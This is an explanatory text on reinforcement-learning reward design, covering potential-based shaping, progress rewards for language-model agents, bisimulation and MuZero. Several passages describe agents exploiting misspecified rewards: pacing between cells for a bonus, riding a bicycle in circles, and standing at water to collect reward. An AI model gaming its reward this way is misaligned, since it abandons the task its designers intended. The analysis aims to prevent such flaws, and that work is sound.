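The designers may have had a practical reason for keeping crash penalties mild. An agent that crashes often early in training will learn to stay parked if the penalty is very large, and then it never learns to drive. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level during training. Their calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers trained their agents with it, so the results describe the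 tasks as written more than what the agents were maximising.

Outcomes can be hard to measure even when the designer knows what matters. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

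*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, which it describes as hard to apply by hand. Searching every traffic situation for unwanted incentives is impractical, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes a few minutes, and that comparison alone exposed seven of the nine.

### How experts choose rewards by trial and error

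Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed people choosing rewards for a simple task. An agent on a small grid has 200 steps and must avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise matches the task exactly.

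The participants were 30 researchers and students with reinforcement learning experience, including 17 PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and the best agents earned a small cash prize. All the available algorithms could learn from the exact reward, yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for intermediate conditions such as thirst.

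53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to express the task in at least one layout. Most of these worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but not when they were in opposite ones. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink for the rest of the episode, collecting 0.3 on most steps.

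Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people think about the numbers. While designing, 83% of participants ranked the conditions by how good each seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition.

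Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess had overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. This figure is less convincing. They counted a participant's final reward function as overfitted if an earlier one that the participant had tried and rejected did much better with any of three standard algorithms. They didn't check whether the final one did better than the rejected one with the participant's own setup, so some of the 15 may have just chosen badly.

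A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that rewards and algorithm settings depend on each other. It trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. However, many of these functions may have been poor descriptions of the task. Changing the discount factor can also change the best policy as well as the speed of learning, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

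Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the learning reward freely and judge every agent by the task reward.

### Choosing a bonus that cannot outrank success

A small bonus can outweigh the main goal if the agent can collect it repeatedly. In version B with a discount factor of 0.99, a coin worth only 0.2 makes endless collecting more rewarding than a delivery worth 10. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another simple case in which giving even slight value to a means of reaching the goal leads to very poor results on the goal itself. The designer therefore has to limit the total bonus as well as the size of each one.

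*Beyond Outcome Rewards* does this for the language-model search agents described earlier. The bonus counts only newly found evidence, so repeating a search earns nothing, and its total can't exceed 0.25, too little to lift a completely wrong answer above a fully correct one. To choose the weight, the researchers recalculated the rewards for 3,840 saved attempts. Among pairs of attempts with unequal answer scores, a weight of 0.25 reversed the order of 0.57% under one measure of retrieval and 1.49% under another. A weight of 1 reversed 1.99% and 3.90%. Training with the bonus may change these rates, because it changes which attempts the agent makes.

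The guarantee applies to single answers but not to averages. An agent that answers correctly one time in five and retrieves no useful evidence averages 0.2, while one that is always wrong but retrieves all of it averages 0.25. If even a small loss of accuracy is unacceptable, the weight has to be smaller still.

Lowering the bonus's weight also has less effect than it seems to. The training algorithm compares five attempts at each question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all five answers are equally wrong, only their bonuses differ, and a weight of 0.05 produces almost the same update as a weight of 1. Each retrieval measure produced an update in 35 of the 183 groups in which every answer scored zero.

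Adding the bonus to the final reward raised the average answer score across seven question sets from 51.25 to between 52.64 and 52.82 out of 100, depending on how the researchers measured retrieval.

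## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Keeping a bonus small limits how far it can distort the goal, but may also give the agent less guidance. Designers can instead calculate the bonuses so that every policy collects the same total from them. The bonuses can then be any size without changing which policy is best.

### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. The agent learns nothing from it until its first success, and an untrained agent can succeed only by chance. In version A of the corridor, an agent that moves at random delivers the parcel in one episode out of four, but in a corridor of 100 cells it would deliver it in only one out of 99. If a lock opens only after 20 correct choices between two buttons, random pressing works about once in a million attempts. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement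 Learning*, Laud (2004) writes that the usual choice in complex tasks is between an oversimplified model and a large amount of training experience.

The first success doesn't end the difficulty, because temporal-difference updates carry its effect back only one state per episode.

A reward of 0 or 1 at the end also carries very little information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the reward is

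$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per episode. This is never more than 1, and it is far less when the agent nearly always fails. Developers of language models often have the model attempt each problem several times and compare the rewards within the group. If all the rewards are equal, there is nothing to compare and the reward produces no update. For groups of eight attempts:

| Chance of success | Bits per episode | Groups with no update |
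|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 99% |

The table is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets 0.08 bits per episode, the same as one that succeeds 1% of the time. More frequent rewards don't necessarily carry more information. A penalty of 1 for every step in a maze is the same whichever way the agent turns, so only the length of the episode distinguishes a good route from a bad one.

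### Feedback in words

A scalar reward also doesn't show why an answer got its score, since two proofs with different mistakes both get 0. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this an information bottleneck and address it by giving a language model written criticism of each step in its reasoning.

A second model, the verifier, reads a failed solution and comments on every step. The program finds the first step the verifier judged wrong. If that is step 4, the program creates four prompts, which restart the solution at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the prompt for step 4, the program includes the criticism and requests a correction. In the other three, it tells the model to continue from steps the verifier accepted. Restarting earlier helps when step 4 failed because of a poor choice at step 2, or when the verifier flagged the wrong step.

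The model then makes several attempts from each restart, and the training algorithm rewards only a correct final answer. The criticism goes into the model's input, where it makes success more likely, and the ordinary scalar reward can then reinforce the successes. Zhang and colleagues report progress on problems that the model had never solved, where every reward had been 0 and comparing them had produced no update.

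They argue that bad criticism does no harm because every attempt that follows it fails, so again there is no update. But a model may reach the right answer despite bad criticism. The update would then reinforce an attempt that at least ended correctly, which is safer than using the verifier's judgment as a reward.

### A bonus that rewards going in circles

Many designers try to solve the problem by rewarding progress. Suppose that in version A the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards cell 5, with no penalty for steps back. With a discount factor of 0.99, delivering the parcel is now worth about 12.8. Pacing between cells 2 and 3 for ever earns 1 on every other move, like collecting coins in version B, and is worth about 50.3, so the best policy no longer delivers the parcel. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivery is still better, by 10.81 to 5.26, so a designer who tested the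 bonus only at that setting would miss the flaw.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) faced this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle, with 1,000 seconds upright as the test, and then to ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. They trained it with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates the estimates for many recent moves at once. An agent that can barely stay upright is very unlikely to reach a distant goal by luck, so they borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology. For example, an animal trainer who wants a pigeon to turn a full circle starts by rewarding a slight turn.

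At first the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, because it earned rewards on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

Penalising each step back by as much as a step forward earns removes the incentive to pace, but only without discounting. In that case, each round trip in the corridor earns 1 and then loses 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty comes one step after the bonus and counts for only 0.9, so the first round trip gains 0.1 and pacing forever gains about 0.53. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about an agent that edits diagrams summarising the shape of a dataset. If the agent's reward for each edit is the resulting improvement, the rewards add up exactly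 to the total improvement only without discounting.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that removes this leftover profit. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

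$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, from $S_0$ to $S_3$, the discounted shaping rewards are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(S_1) - \Phi(S_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(S_2) - \Phi(S_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(S_3) - \Phi(S_2)\big]$$

The terms $\gamma\Phi(S_1)$ and $\gamma^2\Phi(S_2)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping, and leave $\gamma^3\Phi(S_3) - \Phi(S_0)$. For an episode of $T$ steps, the total is

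$$\gamma^T\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as $\gamma^T$ does, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total is $-\Phi(S_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started, so it gives no policy an advantage over another.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to cell 5, which is −3 in cell 2, −2 in cell 3, −1 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

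| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 to 3 | $0.9 \times (-2) + 3$ | 1.2 |
| Cell 3 to 4 | $0.9 \times (-1) + 2$ | 1.1 |
| Cell 4 to 5 | $0.9 \times 0 + 1$ | 1.0 |
| Cell 3 to 2 | $0.9 \times (-3) + 2$ | −0.7 |

A delivery gains $1.2 + 0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.81 \times 1.0 = 3$. Pacing between cells 2 and 3 gains $1.2 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.57$ per round trip, for a discounted total of $0.57/(1-0.81) = 3$ if repeated forever. The value of delivering rises from 8.1 to 11.1 and the value of pacing from 0 to 3, so delivering is still worth 8.1 more.

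The same argument works from any state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some environments. For example, two routes might connect the same two states, with bonuses that add up to more on the first route than on the second. If an environment's ordinary rewards slightly favour the second route, the bonuses will reverse the ranking. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments. The bonus for steps towards cell 5 left delivery as the best policy at a discount factor of 0.9, but the designer had to work out the returns for that corridor to know this. The potential-based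 form makes that calculation unnecessary.

### Endings and other conditions

The easiest condition to forget is that the potential must be zero wherever an episode really ends, including endings the designer doesn't want. In version A, collecting the coin in cell 1 ends the episode, so that cell's potential must be 0 even though it is four cells from the parcel.

Suppose the coin were worth 9, making it better than a delivery worth 8.1. With a potential of 0 in cell 1, shaping adds 3 to both values, so the coin is worth 12 and the delivery 11.1. If the designer instead uses the distance formula to set the potential in cell 1 to −4, the coin's value changes by $0.9 \times (-4) + 3 = -0.6$. The coin is then worth 8.4, less than the delivery's 11.1, so the shaped reward wrongly favors delivering the parcel. When an episode stops because of a time limit, however, the program should keep the last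 state's potential, just as it keeps that state's estimated value.

The shaping formula must also use the same discount factor as the agent's return. Without discounting, every episode has to end, because otherwise the total reward might not converge. For example, the total for an agent pacing back and forth would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Some correct shaping rewards look like mistakes. In version B, where cell 1 doesn't end the episode and has a potential of −4, an agent that pushes against the left-hand wall stays where it is and receives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-4) + 4 = 0.4$ on every step, apparently for doing nothing. But the discounted rewards add up to 4, the same total it would receive starting from cell 1 under any other policy.

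### Why safe shaping can still be slow

The theorem guarantees that the added rewards don't change which policies are best, but not that an agent will find one quickly. For example, using minus the distance to cell 5 as the potential doesn't help the earlier Q-learning agent that collected the coin first and never tried moving right. The coin now gives a reward of $1 + 3 = 4$, so with a step size of 0.5 its estimate becomes 2, while the estimate for moving right is still 0.

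Adding 10 to the potentials of cells 2, 3 and 4 makes them 7, 8 and 9, while the two final cells stay at 0. Taking the coin now gives a reward of $1 - 7 = -6$ and its estimate falls to −3, so the agent moves right in the second episode. Stepping back from cell 3 or cell 4 also gives a negative reward, so the agent tries each of these steps at most once before delivering the parcel in that same episode. The original potentials also satisfy the theorem, but they leave the agent stuck indefinitely.

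The Q-learning error explains the difference. With shaping and estimates $Q'$, the error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a)$$

and regrouping the terms gives

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q'(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

This is the ordinary error, without shaping, for the estimates $Q' + \Phi$. An agent with shaping therefore learns exactly as an agent without shaping would if its estimates started at $\Phi(s)$ instead of zero. High starting estimates make an agent try each action until experience lowers that action's estimate. For example, a coin worth 1 falls below a starting estimate of 7, so the agent tries other actions, but it exceeds a starting estimate of −3, so the agent returns to the coin.

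The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which in the corridor is 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 2, 3 and 4. Every correct move then has a total reward of 0, while taking the coin gives −7.1 and stepping back from cell 3 gives −1.71. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake after one step. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the task, so Ng and colleagues suggest rougher potentials based on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. A rough potential can mislead the agent. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance to the exit draws the agent into dead ends near the exit, and the agent must learn from experience that they lead nowhere.

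### When a different reward suits the agent better

So far the aim has been to leave the best policy unchanged. But an agent with limited memory, computing power or training time may never find that policy, and it can sometimes do better on the designer's goal by pursuing a different goal.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto raised this possibility in 2009. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as an optimal reward problem, with evolution as their model. Evolution selects animals for their success in reproducing, but an animal's own rewards include food, warmth and novelty. In the same way, a designer can score an agent's whole history $h$ with a function $S(h)$ and look for the reward function that leads to the highest average score:

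$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}\big[S(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r\big]$$

The average covers all the environments the agent might face. An agent that could find the best policy for the designer's own score would gain nothing from this search, because no other reward could lead to a higher score. A different reward can therefore help only when the agent's limits keep it from finding that policy.

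Version A shows how much a bonus can improve an agent's score. Suppose the agent knows the corridor perfectly but plans only two moves ahead, replanning after every move, with a discount factor of 0.9. From cell 2 it can foresee the coin but not the parcel, which is three moves away, so it takes the coin and scores 1. Now the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every entry into cell 3. Moving right is worth 2, so the agent goes to cell 3. The parcel is then two moves away, so the agent delivers it and scores 8.1 on the designer's original reward.

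The same bonus stops a slightly better planner from ever delivering the parcel. An agent that plans three moves ahead would have delivered it without help. With the bonus, once the agent reaches cell 4, delivering immediately is worth 10, while going back to cell 3 for another bonus and then delivering is worth $2 + 0.81 \times 10 = 10.1$, so it goes back. It faces the same choice each time it returns to cell 4, and goes back again.

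| Reward | Plans two moves ahead | Plans three moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Coin, scores 1 | Delivery, scores 8.1 |
| Bonus for entering cell 3 | Delivery, scores 8.1 | Paces for ever, scores 0 |
| Potentials of 7, 8 and 9 | Delivery, scores 8.1 | Delivery, scores 8.1 |

The potentials from the previous example work for both agents. When a planner stops after $k$ moves, the sum of its shaping rewards includes a term $\gamma^k\Phi(S_k)$ for the state it expects to reach. This term serves as a rough estimate of the reward beyond the planner's horizon, like the score a chess program gives to a position when it stops calculating.

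A reward chosen to compensate for one agent's weaknesses needs to be checked again whenever the agent changes. This fits what Booth and colleagues found when they changed the discount factor in a food-and-water grid from research by Singh, Lewis and Barto.

### Step-level rewards for language-model agents

The sparse-reward problem is acute for language models that use tools, because one task may take dozens of actions. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about a series of images. An agent might have to read the text in one image, save it, and recall it several images later. A program divides each task into subgoals and checks after every action which ones the agent has completed with valid evidence. Progress is roughly the share of subgoals completed, from 0 to 1.

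The reward for each action is the change in progress, minus a penalty for errors. Losing a subgoal subtracts as much reward as completing it added, so the agent can't gain reward by undoing and redoing its work. The alternative is to reward the current level of progress at every step. If a task has ten equal subgoals and the agent completes one at step 5 of 20, the first method gives 0.1 once, while the second gives 0.1 at each of steps 5 through 20, or 1.6 in all.

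Chen and colleagues compared these methods using the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. They counted an episode as a strict success only if the answer and all the evidence for it were correct.

| Reward for progress | Strict success, 500 episodes | Strict success, 200 new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Level of progress at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |

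Rewarding the level of progress did worse than giving no progress reward. Rewarding the change in progress beat rewarding the level by 3.2 points on the larger set, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6. That interval accounts for the choice of test episodes but not for variation between training runs. The 2-point advantage of rewarding change over giving no progress reward is less certain, and on the same 500 episodes the agent without a progress reward completed a larger share of the subgoals, 54.1% against 51.8%.

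The training algorithm may also make rewarding the agent for its level of progress look worse than it would with other algorithms. It makes an action more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if the reward is negative. Once the agent has completed a subgoal, its level of progress is positive, so even an action that achieves nothing can earn a positive reward and become more likely.

Chen and colleagues build on the theorem of Ng and colleagues, but this progress reward changes the goal, unlike the neutral shaping that Ng and colleagues describe. Without discounting, the changes in progress add up to the final level of progress, which isn't set to zero at the end. An agent that always completes nine of ten equal subgoals therefore averages 0.9, while one that completes all ten half the time and none otherwise averages 0.5, even though only the second ever achieves strict success.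 Rewarding partial progress may still be worthwhile if the agent would otherwise almost never succeed.

A separate test with the 7-billion-parameter model compared the progress reward with a reward for the final answer alone, using the same method of updating individual actions for both agents. The progress reward raised strict success from 53.5% to 60.0%. Part of this gain is expected, because strict success depends on evidence that doesn't affect the final-answer reward.

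Writing a program that recognises every subgoal takes a lot of work. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, use the agent's own successes instead. Their agent attempts each task several times. If some attempts succeed, the longest successful one becomes a reference. A fixed text-comparison model then measures how closely each step of a failed attempt resembles each step of the reference. Steps that match closely earn some credit, so a sensible early move isn't penalised as much as the mistake that ruined the attempt.

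A match earns credit only if it is further along the reference than every match already credited, so an agent that opens the same cupboard five times earns credit for it at most once. The credit affects only the comparison between individual steps. A failed attempt still counts as a failure overall, so even a long one can't outscore a success.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Over three training runs, success averaged 93.7% with the rule and 90.1% when steps could earn the same credit repeatedly. The standard deviations were 4.1 and 1.6 points, so the overall difference could easily be chance. The results by task type are more suggestive. Without the rule, success fell from 90.9% to 77.8% when the agent had to find and place two objects, and from 88.6% to 66.5% when it had to examine an object under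 a lamp, but rose by 2 to 4 points on three easier types. Repeated credit should do more harm on longer tasks, which offer more chances to repeat a step, but the results for single task types vary even more between runs than the overall results do.

The method relies on resemblance between steps, but a step that resembles a useful one may be useless or harmful in a different context. Xu and colleagues found no clear improvement in preliminary tests on mathematics and programming, where a correct step and a subtly wrong one can look almost identical. The method also needs at least one successful attempt in each group to use as a reference. If an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

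## How the reward determines which features of the environment an agent learns

An agent that sees images or text has to learn which differences between its observations matter. Two steps in a transcript can look alike but have different consequences, and two camera images with almost no pixels in common can require the same action. The agent learns this partly from the reward, so a designer can predict before training some of the distinctions the agent will have to make and some it may never make.

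### How prediction errors produce features

In a typical network, an encoder turns an observation into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a head turns the representation into an output, such as a value estimate or the probability of each action. A feature is a property of the environment that the representation distinguishes, such as how close the agent is to a wall. Training adjusts the encoder and the head to reduce errors in the output.

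If two observations have the same representation, the head outputs the same estimate for both. When the observations lead to different returns, that estimate is wrong for at least one of them, and the resulting updates push their representations apart. Separating observations that lead to the same returns would not reduce any error, so the updates don't train the encoder to separate them.

Suppose that in version A of the corridor the walls are red or blue at random in each episode. Let the estimate for cell 4 be $b + wc$, where $c$ is 1 for blue and −1 for red. The correct value is 10 for both colours, so the error is $10 - b - w$ with blue walls and $10 - b + w$ with red ones. Each update changes $w$ by the step size $\alpha$ times the error times $c$. This change averages $-\alpha w$, so the weight on colour shrinks to zero. If a delivery between blue walls gave a reward of 12 instead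 of 10, the average update would be $\alpha(1 - w)$, and the weight would settle at 1.

The encoder's output may still contain information about colour even when the head doesn't use it. The updates don't push the representations of red and blue apart or together, and an untrained encoder usually preserves much of the information in its input.

Value estimates alone can also miss distinctions that the agent needs. In a mirror-image corridor with the parcel on the left, the cell next to the parcel has a value of 10, the same as cell 4, but the correct move is in the opposite direction. A network that estimates only state values could represent these two cells identically, but one that chooses actions must represent them differently.

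### Bisimulation

Bisimulation defines when two states can share a representation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same expected reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. This recursive definition means that no sequence of actions could reveal a difference in the rewards.

Exact equality is too strict in practice, since two states would count as different if their rewards differed by a millionth. Researchers therefore use a distance:

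$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[\,|R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward, $P$ is the distribution of next states, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. It is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$ itself, over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the corridor each move has only one possible result, so $W$ is simply the distance between the two next states. (Some versions multiply the two terms by $1-c$ and $c$. If $c$ equals $\gamma$, this only changes the scale.)

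With a discount factor of 0.9, the distances in version A are:

| Cells | Distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 17.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 18.1 | 1.9 |

For cells 3 and 4, moving right gives the largest difference. The reward for that move is 10 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 3. Afterwards, the episode that started in cell 4 is over, while the agent that started in cell 3 is now in cell 4 and can still collect 10. Discounted, that adds 9 to the difference, for a total of 19. The values of the two cells differ by only 1, because an agent in cell 3 needs just one more step to reach the parcel. The bisimulation distance is larger because it compares the same action in both cells.

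The red and blue versions of a cell give the same rewards and lead to the red and blue versions of the same next cell. The distance between them is therefore at most 0.9 times the largest distance between any red cell and its blue counterpart. Since this holds for every cell, all these distances must be zero, and an agent can ignore the colour without losing any reward.

Suppose that a mistake in the reward function adds 1 for every move between blue walls. The distance between red and blue becomes $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. From cell 2, a delivery is worth 10.81 with blue walls and 8.1 with red ones. Pacing forever between blue walls is worth 10, so moving right is still best with either colour. To predict its returns accurately, the agent has to learn to distinguish the wall colours, even though colour has nothing to do with the parcel and doesn't affect the best move.

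Removing a reward can instead let the agent ignore a feature. If the coin is visible in some episodes and absent in others, the two versions of cell 2 are a distance of 1 apart when the coin gives a reward of 1. When the coin gives no reward, the distance is zero and the agent doesn't need to represent the coin, although it still has to represent that entering cell 1 ends the episode.

These distances consider every action, including those the agent never takes. An on-policy version compares only what happens under the agent's own policy. If the agent always moves right, the coin does not affect the on-policy distances, even if collecting it gives a reward of 1. Such an agent could lose the ability to recognise a coin, and would have to relearn it if the coin's reward rose enough to be worth collecting.

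### Robots in front of moving videos

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used the on-policy distance to train an encoder, in a method they call Deep Bisimulation for Control. The algorithm draws pairs of past steps, $i$ and $j$, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j)\Big)^2$$

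where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the representations, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards, and $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$ are a second network's predictions of the next representations. The distance between two representations thus approaches the bisimulation distance between the states. Unlike ordinary value learning, this pulls equivalent states together. An actor-critic algorithm learns the policy at the same time, and its value errors also adjust the encoder.

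They tested the method on simulated robots that learned from images, including a walker, a running cheetah and a finger that spins an object. The background was plain, a set of drifting coloured circles, or a video of real scenes. They compared the method with others, including SLAC, which learns its representation by reconstructing the images, and a version of their own system that used reconstruction instead of bisimulation. They trained each method ten times.

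With plain backgrounds, SLAC generally did best. With the circles, the bisimulation method performed about the same, while the other methods began to decline. With the videos, the bisimulation method did substantially better than the rest. A network that has to reconstruct the picture must represent the video, which takes up most of the picture and has no effect on the reward.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent to drive a simulated car on a highway with 20 other vehicles. After 100,000 training steps, it drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method that also predicts rewards and future representations. But DeepMDP's crashes were milder, with an average intensity of 1,958 compared with 2,673 for Zhang's agent. Each method had only three training runs.

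The car's reward function may be why better features didn't make its crashes the mildest. The reward is 1 for each metre of progress, minus a ten-thousandth of any collision's impulse in newton-seconds. If the reported intensities use the same unit, a crash of 2,673 lowers the reward by about 0.27, as much as the car gains by driving 27 centimetres. The immediate reward therefore adds little to the distance between a hard crash and a gentle one, and most of any distance has to come from the progress the car loses afterwards.

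The method is also sensitive to random errors in the reward, because it compares single rewards instead of expected ones. If a fair coin toss sets every reward to 0 or 1, the expected rewards are equal everywhere, but two sampled rewards differ by 0.5 on average. Training then pushes apart the representations of states that are bisimilar.

### Models that predict only what planning needs

Some agents learn a model of the environment, which predicts what each action will lead to, and use it to plan. Developers have usually trained such models to predict the next state or observation as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model only has to give the right answers in the calculations the planner will make. The basic calculation is the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and a function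 $v$ that assigns a number to each state, it is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets, at every state. Models that make very different predictions can meet this condition.

In the corridor, let $v$ be the correct values of 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 2, 3 and 4. Moving right from cell 2 really leads to cell 3, which has a value of 9. Imagine a false model in which the move leads to cell 4 with probability 9/19 and otherwise leaves the agent in cell 2. The average value of the next state is

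$$\tfrac{9}{19} \times 10 + \tfrac{10}{19} \times 8.1 = 9$$

so the Bellman update is 8.1 under both models. The false model is completely wrong about where the agent goes, yet right about what the move is worth.

Adding more functions distinguishes the false model from the true one. If $v$ is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, the true average after the move is 0, while the false model gives 9/19. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the true one remains. With five states and two actions, a model of the transitions has 40 free numbers. Once the policies cover both actions, their bound implies that at most 40 remain free with one function, 30 with two linearly independent functions, and 0 with five. A planner usually needs several functions, because its value estimates change as it calculates.

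This freedom helps most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that training a limited model to predict transitions as accurately as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In the painted corridor, a small model trained this way might represent the colour of the walls well and the agent's position poorly, because the colour accounts for more of the image.

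### How MuZero learns its model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program with three connected networks. The representation network turns past observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network turns a hidden state into a policy and a value. MuZero uses all three to search through possible futures before each move.

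To train the networks, the algorithm takes a stretch of past play, feeds in the actions that MuZero actually took over five steps, and compares three predictions with their targets at each step:

- the predicted reward with the reward that MuZero received;
- the predicted value with the result of the game or, in Atari video games, with the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest;
- the predicted policy with the move probabilities that came out of the search.

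MuZero's training never compares the hidden state with the board or the screen, so the hidden state can leave out anything that affects none of the three targets, such as a decorative background.

MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go without being given the rules of each game, which AlphaZero had. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. Predicting rewards, values and policies can evidently teach an agent enough features for very strong play, at least with a lot of experience, such as the 20 billion frames used for the Atari result.

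### When the reward changes

A model that leaves out irrelevant details can fail when a new reward makes one of them relevant. Suppose the designer of the painted corridor changes the reward for a delivery between blue walls to −10 and keeps it at +10 between red walls. If the old hidden state doesn't contain the colour, the best prediction for any delivery is the average, 0, so the agent takes the coin in every episode and scores 1. An agent whose hidden state includes the colour delivers in red corridors and takes the coin in blue ones, for an average of 4.55. The first agent's encoder can learn the colour with more training, but until it does, planning can't make up for the missing information.

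An agent whose model predicts the full image already represents the colour, so it only has to learn a new reward predictor and policy. Whether this justifies modelling so much detail depends on how often the designer expects to change the reward.

A representation learned for one reward can sometimes serve another. Zhang and colleagues prove that a bisimulation representation contains everything that influences the original reward, now or later, so it also works for any new reward that depends only on those things. They trained an encoder while a robot learned to walk, then froze the encoder and successfully used it to train new policies for standing and running. They expect the same encoder to fail if the robot has to pick up objects, because objects don't influence a reward for walking.

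The theorem assumes that the distances in the representation are exactly right. Designers who expect to change the reward can do a rough check by listing what the new reward depends on and asking whether each item could have affected the old one. In the corridor, the parcel's position could have affected the old reward, but the colour of the walls could not.

### When there is hardly any reward

A network learns few features from a sparse reward because the reward is usually the same in every state. In a long corridor with no coin, every reward is 0 until the agent makes its first delivery, and the value targets soon approach 0 too. A network can then predict these targets perfectly while giving every cell the same representation. Bisimulation training has the same weakness because its distances are all 0 when the rewards are all 0.

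This can cause problems even after the first reward arrives. If cells 2, 3 and 4 share one representation, the head can give them only one value, and the best it can do for 8.1, 9 and 10 is their average, 9.03. The network has to separate the cells again before it can learn that one is closer to the parcel than another.

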